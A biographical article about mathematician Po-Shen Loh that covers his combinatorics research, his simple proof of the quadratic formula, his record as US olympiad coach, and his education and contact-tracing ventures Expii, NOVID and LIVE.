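# Po-Shen Loh: mathematician, olympiad coach and education entrepreneur

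## Education and research in combinatorics

Po-Shen Loh (born 1982) is an American mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite structures such as networks. People outside mathematics know him mainly as head coach of the United States team, which came first at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019. More recently, he has become known as a founder of education companies and as a speaker who visits more than 100 cities a year, according to his website, to talk about education after AI.

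### From Madison to Carnegie Mellon

Loh grew up on the edge of Madison, Wisconsin, and went to public schools there. When he was about eleven, his father, a statistics professor, gave him a book of puzzles, one of which asked for four triangles made from six matchsticks. The solution is a pyramid with a triangular base, since the triangles cannot be made flat on a table. Loh still mentions the puzzle when he explains his taste for problems that can be solved by looking at them differently, as he did to Omar Shamout in *Math for the Masses*, a profile for Caltech's magazine.

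In eighth grade, Loh placed third in the country at MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle school students. He writes that the most valuable part may have been meeting people much better than he was. He kept in touch with them over AOL Instant Messenger, and he says he made the national olympiad team half by accident, because he wanted to see these friends again.

Loh won a silver medal for the United States at the 1999 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Bucharest. The IMO is a yearly world contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone on six problems over two days. Every problem requires a proof and is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. About half of the contestants win individual medals. There is no official contest between countries, but people rank them by their contestants' combined scores, out of a maximum of 252. News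 reports that a country "won" the IMO refer to this unofficial ranking.

Loh majored in mathematics at Caltech, where he wrote an optional senior thesis and graduated first in his class in 2004. A computer scientist supervised the thesis, which his faculty adviser called very rare for a mathematics student. It earned an honorable mention for the Morgan Prize, an American award for undergraduate research in mathematics. That same year, he and two teammates came seventh among 3,150 teams in the main international programming contest for universities. He therefore had some background in computing before his later work on an app and a website.

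Loh then spent a master's year at Cambridge on a Churchill Scholarship. He earned his doctorate at Princeton under the combinatorialist Benny Sudakov, with partial funding from a Hertz Fellowship, which supports American doctoral students in science and technology. He finished the work at the end of 2009, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Po-Shen Loh, PhD*, and received the degree in 2010. He has taught at Carnegie Mellon since then. In 2015, the National Science Foundation gave him its CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty. He also holds the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, a US government honor for young researchers.

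### Proving that something exists without finding it

Loh's thesis was titled *Results in Extremal and Probabilistic Combinatorics*, and most of his research is in these two areas. Extremal combinatorics is the study of how large or small a discrete structure can be if it must contain or avoid a given pattern. One of its main tools is the probabilistic method, which proves that an object exists by showing that a random choice produces it with positive probability.

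For example, coin flips can be used to prove that a party of eleven people can exist in which no five all know one another and no five are all strangers. A coin is flipped for each pair of guests to decide whether they know each other. A group of five contains ten pairs, and the chance that all ten flips agree is 2/1024, or 1/512. Eleven people form 462 different groups of five, so the chance that at least one group is all acquaintances or all strangers is at most 462/512. Because this is less than 1, some sequence of flips must produce no such group. This proves that the network exists without the slow work of drawing it by hand.

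Loh uses a quicker illustration for general audiences. In Quanta Magazine's *The Coach Who Led the U.S. Math Team Back to the Top*, he asks the interviewer for a decimal between 0 and 1 and gets 0.2, which is a ratio of whole numbers. A number picked at random from that interval has zero probability of being such a ratio, because almost all the numbers in it are irrational, a kind people don't name when asked.

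With Jacob Fox and Yufei Zhao, Loh worked on the Ramsey–Turán problem, a relative of the party puzzle. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs of acquaintances among N people if no four all know one another and every group of mutual strangers is a tiny fraction of the whole. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1972 that this number cannot be much more than N²/8, roughly a quarter of all pairs, and in 1976 Béla Bollobás and Paul Erdős found a geometric construction that nearly reaches it. It remained unclear how small the largest group of mutual strangers can be when the number of acquainted pairs is near N²/8, and Fox, Loh and Zhao gave nearly matching upper and lower bounds.

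### The increasing-triples problem

A proof that uses random choices can show that an object exists without giving an example, but mathematicians also want examples. Loh was analyzing an explicit construction of tournaments, which are networks where an arrow joins every pair of points, when he came across a question that needs no background. In *Directed paths*, Loh (2015) asked how long a list of triples of whole numbers between 1 and n can be if every triple must exceed every earlier one in at least two of the three coordinates.

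Each triple must beat every earlier triple, not just the one immediately before it, because the two-out-of-three rule can produce a cycle. For example, (2,3,1) beats (1,2,3) and (3,1,2) beats (2,3,1), but (1,2,3) beats (3,1,2). Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, in which a majority can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

It is easy to prove that the list has at most n² triples. If two triples had the same first and second coordinates, they could differ only in the third, so neither could exceed the other in two places. Each pair of values for the first two coordinates therefore occurs at most once, and there are n² such pairs.

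Counting in binary produces a long list. For n = 4, the list comes from reading the numbers from 000 to 111 two digits at a time, where 00 stands for 1, 01 for 2, 10 for 3 and 11 for 4.

| Binary number | Digits 1 and 2 | Digits 1 and 3 | Digits 2 and 3 | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 | (1,1,1) |
| 001 | 00 | 01 | 01 | (1,2,2) |
| 010 | 01 | 00 | 10 | (2,1,3) |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 | (2,2,4) |
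| 100 | 10 | 10 | 00 | (3,3,1) |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 | (3,4,2) |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 | (4,3,3) |
| 111 | 11 | 11 | 11 | (4,4,4) |

Between any row and a later one, the leftmost digit that changes must increase. That digit appears in exactly two of the three coordinates, so both of those increase. The same method works with m possible digits instead of two. There are m³ three-digit numbers in base m, and each two-digit reading takes m² values, so setting n = m² gives a list of n^(3/2) triples. For n = 100, a list of 1,000 triples is possible and a list of more than 10,000 is not, and the problem is to close the gap between these bounds.

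*Directed paths* builds on a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved in 1935, which says that any N different numbers in a row contain a rising or falling subsequence of at least √N terms. The theorem can be restated with colors. If N points are placed in order and every pair is colored red or blue, some path of forward steps, all in one color, passes through at least √N points. Loh allowed three colors and asked for a path that misses at least one of them. Each point can be labeled with three numbers, which are the lengths of the longest paths ending there that miss the first, second and third colors. The step from an earlier point to a later one has a single color, so it extends the two kinds of path that may use that color. The labels therefore form a list of triples in which two of the three numbers rise from any earlier triple to any later one.

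Loh proved that the translation also works in reverse, so the two problems are equivalent. An upper limit of n² for triples corresponds to a guaranteed path of √N points, and a limit of n^(3/2) corresponds to a path of N^(2/3) points. *1-color-avoiding paths, special tournaments, and incidence geometry* (2016) describes the question as perhaps the simplest open generalization of the Erdős–Szekeres theorem.

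Loh's own progress on the problem was tiny, but his route was unexpected. He turned the list into a network with n points on the left and n on the right. Each triple (x, y, z) becomes a line from left point x to right point y, with the label z, so there are as many lines as triples. Lines with the same label never share an endpoint, by the argument that gave n². Loh proved the stronger result that no line with another label connects any two of their endpoints either.

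Suppose one did. Then the list would contain (x, y′, z), (x′, y, z) and (x, y, z′). Say the first comes before the second. They agree in z, so x < x′ and y′ < y. The first and third agree in x, so their other two coordinates must change in the same direction, and since y′ < y, we get z < z′. But from the second to the third, the first coordinate falls, the second stays the same and the third rises, so neither triple exceeds the other in two coordinates, which breaks the rule.

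Imre Ruzsa and Szemerédi proved that networks that split up in this way must have far fewer than n² lines once n is large. The best version of their theorem, due to Fox, lowers Loh's limit from n² to a constant times n²/e^(log* n), where log* n is the number of times you have to take the logarithm (to base 2) to get from n down to 1. Because log* n does not rise above 5 until n has 19,729 digits, the improvement is tiny for any practical n, but it shows that the true limit grows more slowly than n².

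Loh's networks satisfy more conditions than the theorem of Ruzsa and Szemerédi uses. He showed that a slightly stronger condition of the same type limits the number of lines to about n^(3/2). The networks that come from triples satisfy only an ordered version of that condition. If the same bound held for the ordered version, it would settle the problem.

"I thought it had to be trivial, it's so easy to describe," Loh told an interviewer. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and Jason Long quote the remark in *The length of an s-increasing sequence of r-tuples* (2016) and add that they are not done either. They proved that a list can have at most n^(2−ε) triples for some fixed ε above zero, which improves the exponent, as Loh's bound did not. Their proof builds up from one particular n for which the maximum length is already below n² by a decent margin. No computer can search far enough to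 find such an n, so the proof relies on Loh's smaller 2015 improvement to supply one. The resulting n is enormous, which makes ε minute.

Gowers and Long conjectured that n^(3/2) is the right answer. Their computer search found the longest lists for n from 1 to 5, which have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 triples and never exceed n^(3/2). Two lists can also be multiplied together, so a single list longer than n^(3/2), for any n, could be multiplied by itself repeatedly to show that the true exponent is greater than 3/2. Gowers and Long looked for such a list and found none.

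Other evidence gives reason for caution about the conjecture. For lists with four coordinates, of which two must rise, the analogous formula predicts at most 9 entries when n = 3, but a computer found a list of 10. Without the order, when one of any two triples must simply beat the other, there are sets of about n^1.546 triples. A proof of the conjecture would have to use both the order and the fact that there are three coordinates, and nobody has explained how to do this.

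More recent work has moved the surroundings of the problem more than the problem itself:

- Mulrenin, Pohoata and Zakharov (2024), in *Color Avoidance for Monotone Paths*, colored groups of three points instead of pairs. To force a path of length n in a single color, with two colors in play, one needs exponentially many points. With three colors and a path that may use two of them, n⁹ points are enough.
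- Fox, Sudakov and Wigderson (2025), in *Color-avoiding directed paths in tournaments*, raised the number of colors. With enough colors there is always a path that misses one of them and has N^(1−ε) points, for ε as small as you like. Two of these three are Loh's former coauthor and his doctoral adviser. For three colors they report nothing better than the bounds of Loh and of Gowers and Long.
- Choi, Lee and Tran (2026), in *Tower heights for color-avoiding Ramsey numbers of monotone paths*, took groups of k points and a path that may use p colors. They proved that, once there are many colors to choose from, the number of points needed is a tower of exponentials whose height is (k−1)/p, rounded up.

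In June 2026, Choi and colleagues still gave n^(3/2) as a conjecture and n^(2−ε) as the best known upper bound, both unchanged since Gowers and Long's work ten years earlier.

### Quadratic equations without guessing

In 2019 Loh wrote about a far more elementary subject, the quadratic formula. He was filming lessons that explained advanced ideas to young students, and had been working through the middle school curriculum looking for simpler explanations. While teaching a puzzle about finding two numbers from their sum and product, he saw a way to find them without trial and error. He later realized that the method solves every quadratic equation, and published the argument in *A Simple Proof of the Quadratic Formula* (Loh, 2019).

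To solve x² − 8x + 12 = 0, students learn to look for two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12, usually by guessing. Loh instead notes that two numbers with sum 8 have average 4, so they must be 4 − u and 4 + u for some u. Their product, 16 − u², must equal 12, so u² = 4. Taking u = 2 gives the solutions 2 and 6.

The method also works when the solutions are not whole numbers. For x² − 2x + 4 = 0, the two numbers are 1 ± u, the product condition is 1 − u² = 4, and u² = −3 gives the complex solutions 1 ± i√3. For x² + Bx + C = 0, the same steps give −B/2 ± √(B²/4 − C), which is the quadratic formula when the coefficient of x² is 1. Students only have to name an unknown and multiply, whereas in the usual proof, completing the square, they must add and subtract B²/4 before they can see the reason for doing so.

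The ingredients of Loh's method were not new. Babylonian scribes found two numbers from their sum and product in the same way nearly 4,000 years ago, and Diophantus did so around the year 250. Factoring is also centuries old. Loh was not the first to combine these ideas either. After an early version of his article had spread online, readers pointed him to "Factoring Quadratics", a two-page article by John Savage published in *The Mathematics Teacher* in 1989. Loh acknowledges that it overlaps with his own in almost all the calculations. Gowers had also used a similar approach in a 2007 blog post while deriving a formula for cubic equations.

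Loh's own claim is narrower. He wrote that he had found no earlier reference that gives the same teaching method with every step justified, and that he would be very surprised if nobody had thought of it before. Savage factored into (x + p)(x + q) and changed the signs at the end, and Loh says some of Savage's steps run in the wrong logical direction, though that is easy to repair. Gowers assumed at the outset that two solutions exist. Loh instead finds two numbers with the required sum and product, which gives a factorization, and the factorization shows that there are no other solutions. A beginner can follow this without taking a theorem on trust. The case for using the method in schools rests on the simplicity of the argument; Loh's article reports no classroom trial.

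## Coaching the United States olympiad team

### From grader to head coach

Loh returned to the olympiad in 2002, three years after winning his own medal. He was a sophomore at Caltech when a friend suggested that he apply to be a grader at the summer camp that trains the American team. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the camp, now called the Mathematical Olympiad Program (MOP). Loh hesitated because he thought there were better people for the job. By the end of that June the camp had voted him best lecturer, he told Quanta Magazine. He was the team's deputy leader at the 2004 IMO in Athens and again from 2010 to 2013, according to the Hertz Foundation's *U.S.A. is #1 at International Mathematical Olympiad*.

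Sources disagree about whether Loh became head coach in 2013 or 2014, presumably because some count from 2013, when the MAA offered him the job. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2013 lists Zuming Feng as leader and Loh as deputy at that July's olympiad. Dunbar (2014) announced the appointment in *Po-Shen Loh Appointed USA IMO Team Leader*, in the April/May 2014 issue of the MAA's magazine, and Loh first led the team that summer. MAA's *USA Earns Second Place at 64th International Mathematical Olympiad* (2023) still names him as leader, while its *USA Earns First Place at 65th International Mathematical Olympiad* (2024) names John Berman and calls Loh the former leader. Loh therefore led the team at ten olympiads, from 2014 to 2023. He continued to run the camp through the summer of 2024.

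### Choosing the team and training it

Students compete for the team's six places through a series of exams, rather than simply being picked by the head coach. More than 300,000 students a year enter the MAA's American Mathematics Competitions. The best advance to the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and then to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs, as the IMO does. High scorers there are invited to MOP, a free three-week camp in June for about 60 American students.

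Near the end of the camp, students who will still be in high school the following year take another exam. The top scorers take selection tests during the school year, and these tests and the next USA Mathematical Olympiad decide the six places on the team. *Report on the 63rd Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, 2025) calls this whole year-long process MOP, while other accounts use the name only for the camp.

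By the time the camp opens, the six contestants already know that they are on the team, and the IMO is only weeks away. Loh told Quanta Magazine that a coach who wanted to win would spend those weeks teaching competition tricks day and night, until the students could take the exam apart "like robots". He instead used some of the time for evening seminars, where speakers described their current research or applications of mathematics. Loh gives the example of quantum algorithms for factoring numbers, which no IMO problem will ever require. In two later summers, the camp shared the Carnegie Mellon campus with an international research conference, so the students could walk over and watch. In MAA's *Going Beyond Borders with Mathematics*, Loh explains why he didn't just give strong students more problems: "I said, no, I'll bring them professionals."

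His most visible change came in 2016, when he began inviting contestants from other countries to train with the Americans. The American program paid all their expenses and taught them everything it taught its own students. In 2018 the camp had 20 visitors from 10 countries alongside 60 students from the United States and Canada, according to *Team USA solves for victory at international math competition* (2018). The invitations stopped for three summers during the pandemic. Loh wanted the American students at the camp, most of whom would never go to an IMO, to have a chance to get to know their peers from abroad.

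When he discussed the job with Michael Pearson, the MAA's executive director, Loh warned that the team would probably do worse under his coaching. He wanted to maximize the number of students he would read about in *The New York Times* 20 years later, rather than concentrate on winning.

### Ten olympiads

The team did not do worse. The ranks and scores below come from the official results, including the IMO's team pages and its *Contestant Persistency*, which lists every American contestant's score.

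| Year | US rank | US score (out of 252) | Gold medals (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 | 193 | 5 |
| 2015 | 1 | 185 | 5 |
| 2016 | 1 | 214 | 6 |
| 2017 | 4 | 148 | 3 |
| 2018 | 1 | 212 | 5 |
| 2019 | 1 (tied with China) | 227 | 6 |
| 2020 | 3 | 183 | 3 |
| 2021 | 4 | 165 | 4 |
| 2022 | 3 | 207 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 222 | 5 |

The United States had last won in 1994, when all six of its contestants had perfect scores. In 2015 it beat China by 185 points to 181, with South Korea third on 161, according to Newswise's *U.S. Team Takes First Place at International Mathematical Olympiad* (2015). One more solution by a Chinese student would have put China first. The 2019 result was even closer, with the United States and China tied on 227 and South Korea on 226, according to *IMO 2019 Aftermath* by the olympiad coach Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2019).

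In 2017 South Korea, China and Vietnam all finished ahead of the United States, and no American scored a point on the third problem, according to the IMO. The pandemic moved the 2020 and 2021 contests online. In 2021 five of the Americans took the exam at five venues across three time zones, and the sixth took it in Macau, according to the MAA's *Team USA Earns Fourth Place at 62nd International Mathematical Olympiad* (2021). The team finished behind China, Russia and South Korea, and earned only 2 of the 42 points available on the second problem.

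Raw scores are a poor way to compare teams from different years, because the difficulty of the problems changes. The American team that won in 2015 scored 5 points fewer than the one that came third in 2013. Loh's last team came second with 222 points, although three of his four winning teams had scored less.

### How much was due to the coach

Loh told the MAA that the US team won "not because I taught them anything" but because the students were good. But *Team USA solves for victory at international math competition* reported in 2018 that several people at the association credited his teaching for the run of victories.

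The United States team was already strong when Loh took over. Education Next's *Americans Win Gold at Math Olympiad* (2016) notes that it had finished in the top five every year but one since 2000. The exception was 2009, when it came sixth. Its average rank was 3.4 over the ten olympiads before Loh became leader, from 2004 to 2013, and 2.2 over his ten. The improvement was modest, and results at the top were close enough that a few points could have changed it noticeably.

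The improvement also began before 2014. From 2006 to 2009 the team came fifth, fifth, third and sixth, and from 2010 to 2013 it came third, second, third and third. Loh became deputy leader in 2010, so he may have helped from then on, but the timing fits equally well with a stronger supply of students, one of the explanations he gave after the 2015 win. In Caltech's *Po-Shen Loh (BS ’04) Leads Math Olympiad Team to Victory*, he says that online materials let motivated students reach advanced mathematics younger, and that more 13-year-olds than ever were taking calculus. If the pool of students improved during his term, it probably gained more in strength than in size, since the MAA reported more than 300,000 entrants in its contests in 2017 and about 300,000 in 2024.

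Loh told Caltech that some of the 2015 problems were unusual, which "leveled the playing field a bit" and gave his team an opening. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. wins gold at International Math Olympiad for first time since 1994* (2015), that "we were definitely not expecting to win." The win may have been luck, but it could also count in favor of his methods, since unfamiliar problems reward students who have not relied on drilling. One contest is not enough to tell which.

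Loh coached the team for three weeks in June, and he told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the MAA and some 20 assistant coaches provided most of the support during the rest of the year. Many of these coaches were former contestants. Berman was on the 2009 team, came to the 2015 IMO as an assistant and later succeeded Loh as leader. Yang Liu won gold medals in 2014 and 2015 and was deputy leader by 2019.

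The years since Loh left are the closest thing to a test of how much the team's results depended on him. Under Berman, the United States came first in 2024 with 192 points and second in 2025 with 216. MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) reports another second place, among a record 117 teams. The average rank for these three years is 1.7, better than Loh's. Loh's influence did not end immediately, since the 2024 team still trained at a camp he ran, and one contestant, Alexander Wang, was on every team from Loh's last in 2023 through 2026. But the results clearly did not depend on having him as leader. Team rankings cannot show whether he left behind a better program or whether it would have been about as good without him.

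Loh expected that spending less of the camp on test preparation would lower the team's placing, but the record shows no sign that it did. Either the contestants had already drilled enough before they reached him, which is likely for students who had got through that many exams, or more drilling would not have helped much.

It is too early to judge Loh by his own standard, because 20 years from his first IMO as leader is 2034. He points out that Quanta Magazine has already featured three members of his 2015 and 2016 teams, Ryan Alweiss, Yang Liu and Ashwin Sah, for their research. Their record is impressive, but earlier teams also produced famous researchers. Peter Shor, who won a silver medal for the United States in 1977, later discovered the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. Showing that Loh's camp made a difference would require comparing its students with equally talented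 ones from earlier years, which nobody appears to have done.

### The all-male teams

After the second win, Education Week (2016) pointed out that neither winning team had included a girl. It cited a calculation by the news site FiveThirtyEight that American teams had averaged one girl every five years since 1993. All 60 places on Loh's ten teams went to boys.

Girls made up about 10 percent of all IMO contestants from 2014 to 2023, by the counts in the IMO's *Results*. At that rate, the American teams' 60 places would have included about six girls, but they included fewer. Other leading countries also sent few girls. In 2023 the four highest-ranked teams were all male, according to the IMO.

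Quanta Magazine asked Loh what he could do about it. He answered that enough people first have to want to learn the unusual skills the olympiad requires. He said that when he gives talks, he can tell who looks uncomfortable and tries to help them feel they belong. His approach addresses who enters the contests, which matters because exam scores determine the team, but it addresses less directly the students who drop out or fall behind before the last round.

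He had a more direct influence on the camp, MOP, and told the MAA that he had tried to secure funding for students who are not male to attend. He gave most of the credit for progress to Rachel Zhang and Meghal Gupta, who led the American team at the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, a separate contest that the United States won in 2019.

In 2024 Jessica Wan became the first young woman on the US team since 2007, and she placed fifth in the world. According to the MAA (2025), Hannah Fox joined the team in 2025 and won the medal for the top female scorer in the Americas. Both joined after Loh stepped down as leader, although he still ran the camp where Wan prepared for the IMO.

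### Carnegie Mellon's team and the IMO Foundation

Loh also coached undergraduates. Carnegie Mellon University's *Po-Shen Loh appointed National Lead Coach for the USA International Mathematical Olympiad* (2014) describes him as the university's organizer for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Under his coaching, the university's team later ranked first in North America for the first time, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's conference biography *Po-Shen Loh*. A Putnam team, like the national team, depends heavily on recruitment, and Carnegie Mellon was by then attracting former olympiad contestants.

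Since 2023 Loh has been the first vice president for advancement at the IMO Foundation, which supports the international contest. Before he left the US team, he asked whether anyone had ever held a reunion for former IMO contestants and learned that nobody had. He now organizes one every year. It overlaps with the last two days of the olympiad and continues for two more, according to Johnson in *Po-Shen Loh*, a profile for Carnegie Mellon. He got the idea from working with the university's alumni office, where he saw how much former students could do for an institution that stayed in touch with them. At the 2024 olympiad in Bath, the first after his term as US leader, he spent much of his time talking with teams from countries such as Rwanda, Malaysia and Ghana. "I'm not actually here to represent one particular country anymore," he said.

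## Expii, NOVID and LIVE

### Expii

Loh started his first company, Expii, just as he was taking over the olympiad team. In the fall of 2013 he had dinner with Ray Li, a Carnegie Mellon freshman whom he had coached for contests, and they discussed a website that would index all the educational material on the internet. They had decided to go ahead by the end of the semester and had incorporated by January 2014, as Li recalls in Carnegie Mellon University's *Colossal Collaboration*. This is probably why some sources date Expii to 2013 and others to 2014.

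While universities were putting whole courses online, each with its own version of calculus, Loh wanted the public to build one shared set of mathematics and science lessons, as volunteers had built Wikipedia. Expii's team wrote a simplified coding language so people who couldn't program could make interactive lessons. Anyone could submit an explanation, so one topic could have several in different styles. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Numbers Count*, algorithms rated the difficulty of each problem and paired it with coaching, so students could practice on problems that were hard for them but not impossible.

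Expii is free to use. Investors funded its start, and its entry in Wellfound's startup directory, *Expii Funding Information*, lists a single round of $1.31 million. Later money came from paid courses. In 2019 Loh launched the Daily Challenge, a series of recorded lessons for the top tenth of students in sixth to eighth grade. More than 2,500 students signed up as the pandemic began, and Loh used the revenue to improve the courses, according to *How Po-Shen Loh Is Changing The Way People Think About Math*, a case study by Thinkific, which hosts the courses.

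During the pandemic, Loh's team reported more than 500,000 visitors a month to the Expii website. *Innovations*, a page on Loh's own site, now puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. Traffic on that scale suggests that students find the explanations useful, but Expii has not published any test of how much students learn from them. Expii, a for-profit business, has also become the parent company for Loh's other projects. Loh is its chief executive and majority owner.

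### NOVID

Hertz Fellows promise to use their skills in a national emergency. In March 2020 a senior member of the Hertz community wrote to remind them of this promise. The next day, Loh was reading a student's thesis on networks when it struck him that COVID-19 was the first pandemic with smartphones, he told Shamout. Nearly two dozen Carnegie Mellon students and alumni helped him build NOVID, a free app that Expii initially paid for, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Mathematical Sciences' Po-Shen Loh creates coronavirus tracking app NOVID* (2020).

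Other COVID-19 apps alerted people after they had been near someone infected. Loh explains how NOVID differed with a chain of four people: you, your housemate, the housemate's coworker, and the coworker's husband, Bob. If Bob tests positive, an ordinary app alerts only his wife and asks her to quarantine. NOVID also tells your housemate that there is a case two steps away, and you that there is one three steps away, without naming Bob. If Bob's wife then tests positive, the nearest case is two steps from you. You can wear a better mask or cancel a dinner before the infection reaches your home, whereas an ordinary app would not alert you until your housemate tested positive.

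NOVID showed cases up to 12 steps away in a user's network of contacts on a bar chart, which users could replay like a weather radar. Loh thought this was more useful than counting cases by postal code, since a user's contact might live across town.

To map these contacts, the app gave each phone a random identifier and searched for other phones running NOVID. Bluetooth signal strength roughly indicates distance, but the signal passes through walls, so neighbors in adjoining rooms can look like close contacts. NOVID also had phones exchange near-ultrasonic sounds, which walls block. In a test that Emily Payne reported for Carnegie Mellon, the app correctly classified 99.8 percent of faraway encounters, so it raised few false alarms. The figure doesn't measure how many close encounters the app caught.

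The map needed much less precision. It linked two people if, in the past 14 days, they had spent 15 minutes within about 10 meters of each other or three hours on the same Wi-Fi access point. The app did not use GPS or ask for names, but a central server stored the pattern of contacts.

In Spectrum News' *How Close Are You to COVID-19?* (2020), Loh said, "Our app is designed to protect you from others," while other apps protected other people from you. In *Flipping the Perspective in Contact Tracing* (2020), he argued that few people would obey an anonymous request to quarantine when their chance of being infected was probably below 10 percent and the benefit went mostly to others. He expected people to be roughly ten times as likely to act on a warning that helped them avoid infection, but this estimate was theoretical, and he left it to behavioral scientists to measure the real figure.

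Loh slightly overstated the contrast with other apps. According to *Don't get it or don't spread it*, a study of how to motivate precautions against COVID-19, an ordinary alert also benefits its recipient, who can get tested and treated sooner. NOVID also still relied on altruism for reports of positive tests, because people gained nothing by reporting their own.

Loh's partial solution was to let the known contacts of an infected person report too. Suppose that person has ten such contacts, and each of the eleven people independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting. The chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 percent.

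### The Georgia Tech pilot

A map of contacts is useful only if enough people are on it. Loh calculated that large connected groups would appear once about 3/d of a community had the app, where d is the number of contacts a typical person has in two weeks. On a campus d may be over 30, so 10 percent would be enough. Each user would then have about three contacts who were also users.

Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta, tried NOVID in the 2020–21 academic year alongside its regular contact tracing. Administrators announced it in a campus newsletter on August 17, 2020, the first day of classes, and again at a town hall three days later. In *Lessons Learned in Piloting a Digital Personalized COVID-19 “Radar”*, Loh, Bershteyn and Yee (2022) used the app's anonymous records to study how many people adopted it and how well connected those users were.

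The number of active users rose from 41 to 3,704 after the announcements and soon peaked at 3,723. That would be 30 percent of the 12,370 people on campus each day, but the count includes some contacts who were not on campus. Counting only users who were ever in a connected group of at least 200 gives 1,633, or 13 percent of the people on campus.

The data fit Loh's network calculation well. Groups of connected users began to merge at about 10 percent adoption, and at the peak 60 to 70 percent of on-campus users belonged to a large network. The largest connected group had 710 users in early September, shrank to 4 during the winter break and recovered to 898 in March, as one would expect if the app was recording real meetings.

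His theory that the app would spread through self-interest did less well. Loh and colleagues had expected more people to join as the map became more informative, but use declined through the fall. A campaign of door hangers in the dormitories and a public seminar raised the number of users only from 2,512 to 2,661. The researchers concluded that promotion by administrators works better than grassroots promotion.

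Georgia Tech was not a fair test of NOVID, because about 70 percent of the phones there were iPhones, and the app could not detect contact between two iPhones until January 6, 2021. iPhone users also could not report a positive test until September 9, 2020. Most people who installed the app in August, when interest was highest, therefore got an incomplete map.

The study did not measure infections, so it cannot show whether the warnings prevented any. It notes that even 13 percent was more than exposure apps typically achieved in the United States. But that level is easier to reach on a campus where administrators promote an app than across a whole state, and the Apple and Google alert system was not available in Georgia as an alternative.

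That system was also the main technical obstacle for NOVID. Apple and Google controlled the only reliable way for iPhones to detect one another by Bluetooth when an app was not on screen. They let apps use it only to alert direct contacts, without the central map that NOVID needed. Britain's first attempt at an app outside the system detected only 4 percent of iPhones. Loh's team found a way around the problem, partly by using Wi-Fi, but the fix reached Georgia Tech shortly before the spring vaccine rollout.

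MIT Solve's *NOVID*, the team's application to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program for social ventures, gives a total of 117,000 devices worldwide. Carnegie Mellon had 400 connected users, but no site had yet deployed all the features. The team predicted the app would serve between 1 and 10 million people within a year. Loh's website now lists NOVID under "Innovation history".

### LIVE

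The pandemic also moved schools onto Zoom, where teachers often turned off the chat because students used it to troll. Loh noticed that children who ignored a video lesson happily watched livestreams, where hosts talk to each other and the audience's comments appear on screen. He launched LIVE, a mathematics program in that format, at the end of 2021, according to the Star Tribune.

Two high school students host each class on camera. A typical class has 20 to 30 middle school students, according to LIVE's *Algebra Basics*, although the program's main page lists 40. The hosts present an unfamiliar problem without first demonstrating a method. Students type their ideas into a chat, and the ideas moderators approve appear on screen for everyone.

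The hosts then try to build a solution from these suggestions. They follow the "yes, and" rule of improvisational comedy, so if an answer is wrong, they praise whatever is right in it before correcting the rest. When a quiet student types something promising, they invite that student on screen to explain it. After the discussion, a host asks what Prof. Loh thinks, and the stream cuts to a recording of Loh explaining the problem.

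A professional actor and two teaching assistants with strong mathematics skills help off camera. According to Carroll's *Expii Rolls Out Interactive On-Line Learning Platform With a New Twist*, the hosts take an improv class together before they teach any mathematics, and the actor discreetly advises them on their speaking during the lessons.

Loh got the idea for this arrangement from his olympiad students. He told Thinkific that some of the strongest had great difficulty getting into top universities, and he thought better interpersonal skills would help. To improve at speaking, they needed something to talk about while a professional listened, and mathematics was the easiest subject for them.

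| Participant | Contributes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Middle school students and their parents | $499 for a 20-hour introductory course | Live classes in contest mathematics |
| High school instructors | Mathematical skill and teaching time | Pay and coaching in communication |
| Actors | Coaching during the class | Pay |
| Expii | Curriculum, recordings and software | Tuition |

The price is just under $25 an hour, up from about $20 when the same course cost $399. At full price, a class of 20 to 30 students brings in roughly $500 to $750 an hour, which has to pay five people and cover production. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Cultivating Critical Thinkers in the Age of AI*, the program employs more than 100 high school students.

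It also makes a profit. Cohen (2023), in *The Brilliant Math Coach Teaching America's Kids to Outsmart AI*, reports that Loh used the profits to pay for a lecture tour that cost about $50,000 and also advertised the company. Loh says the profits also fund free classes in rural areas and inner cities.

Thinkific counted 10,983 sign-ups from more than 30 countries since 2019, but that total includes the recorded courses. LIVE's web pages have student reviews and footage of classes, but no current enrollment figures or measurements of learning. The journalists who have profiled the program cite no independent study. Parents' willingness to pay shows that they value the classes, but not that students learn more in them than they would elsewhere.

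The evidence about the instructors has a similar problem. LIVE advertises that more than half of those who graduated from high school in one particular year went to MIT, Princeton or Harvard. But it selects instructors from the top finishers in national contests, many of whom would have had a good chance of admission without LIVE's acting coaching.

### Problem-solving and fundamental skills

Prothero (2025), in *Want to Prepare Students for Navigating an AI-Driven World?*, reports that some mathematics teachers object to emphasizing problem-solving and interpersonal skills because they would put fundamental skills first. Loh addresses this only indirectly in the same interview. He says everyone should be able to do middle school contest problems, which use fractions, percentages, logic and some geometry in unfamiliar ways but need no trigonometry, logarithms or calculus. He wants a problem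 to be hard enough that solving it takes about 20 students discussing it together.

On this view, students practice the fundamentals while they solve problems. That is plausible for students who already know the basics, but someone who can't add fractions may have little to contribute to the discussion. LIVE's courses are for students who already know decimals, fractions and percentages, and the Daily Challenge was meant for the top tenth of students. Loh's classes therefore build on fundamental skills more than they replace them, and their popularity is weak evidence of whether the same approach would suit a class still learning those skills.

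### Incentives as a design principle

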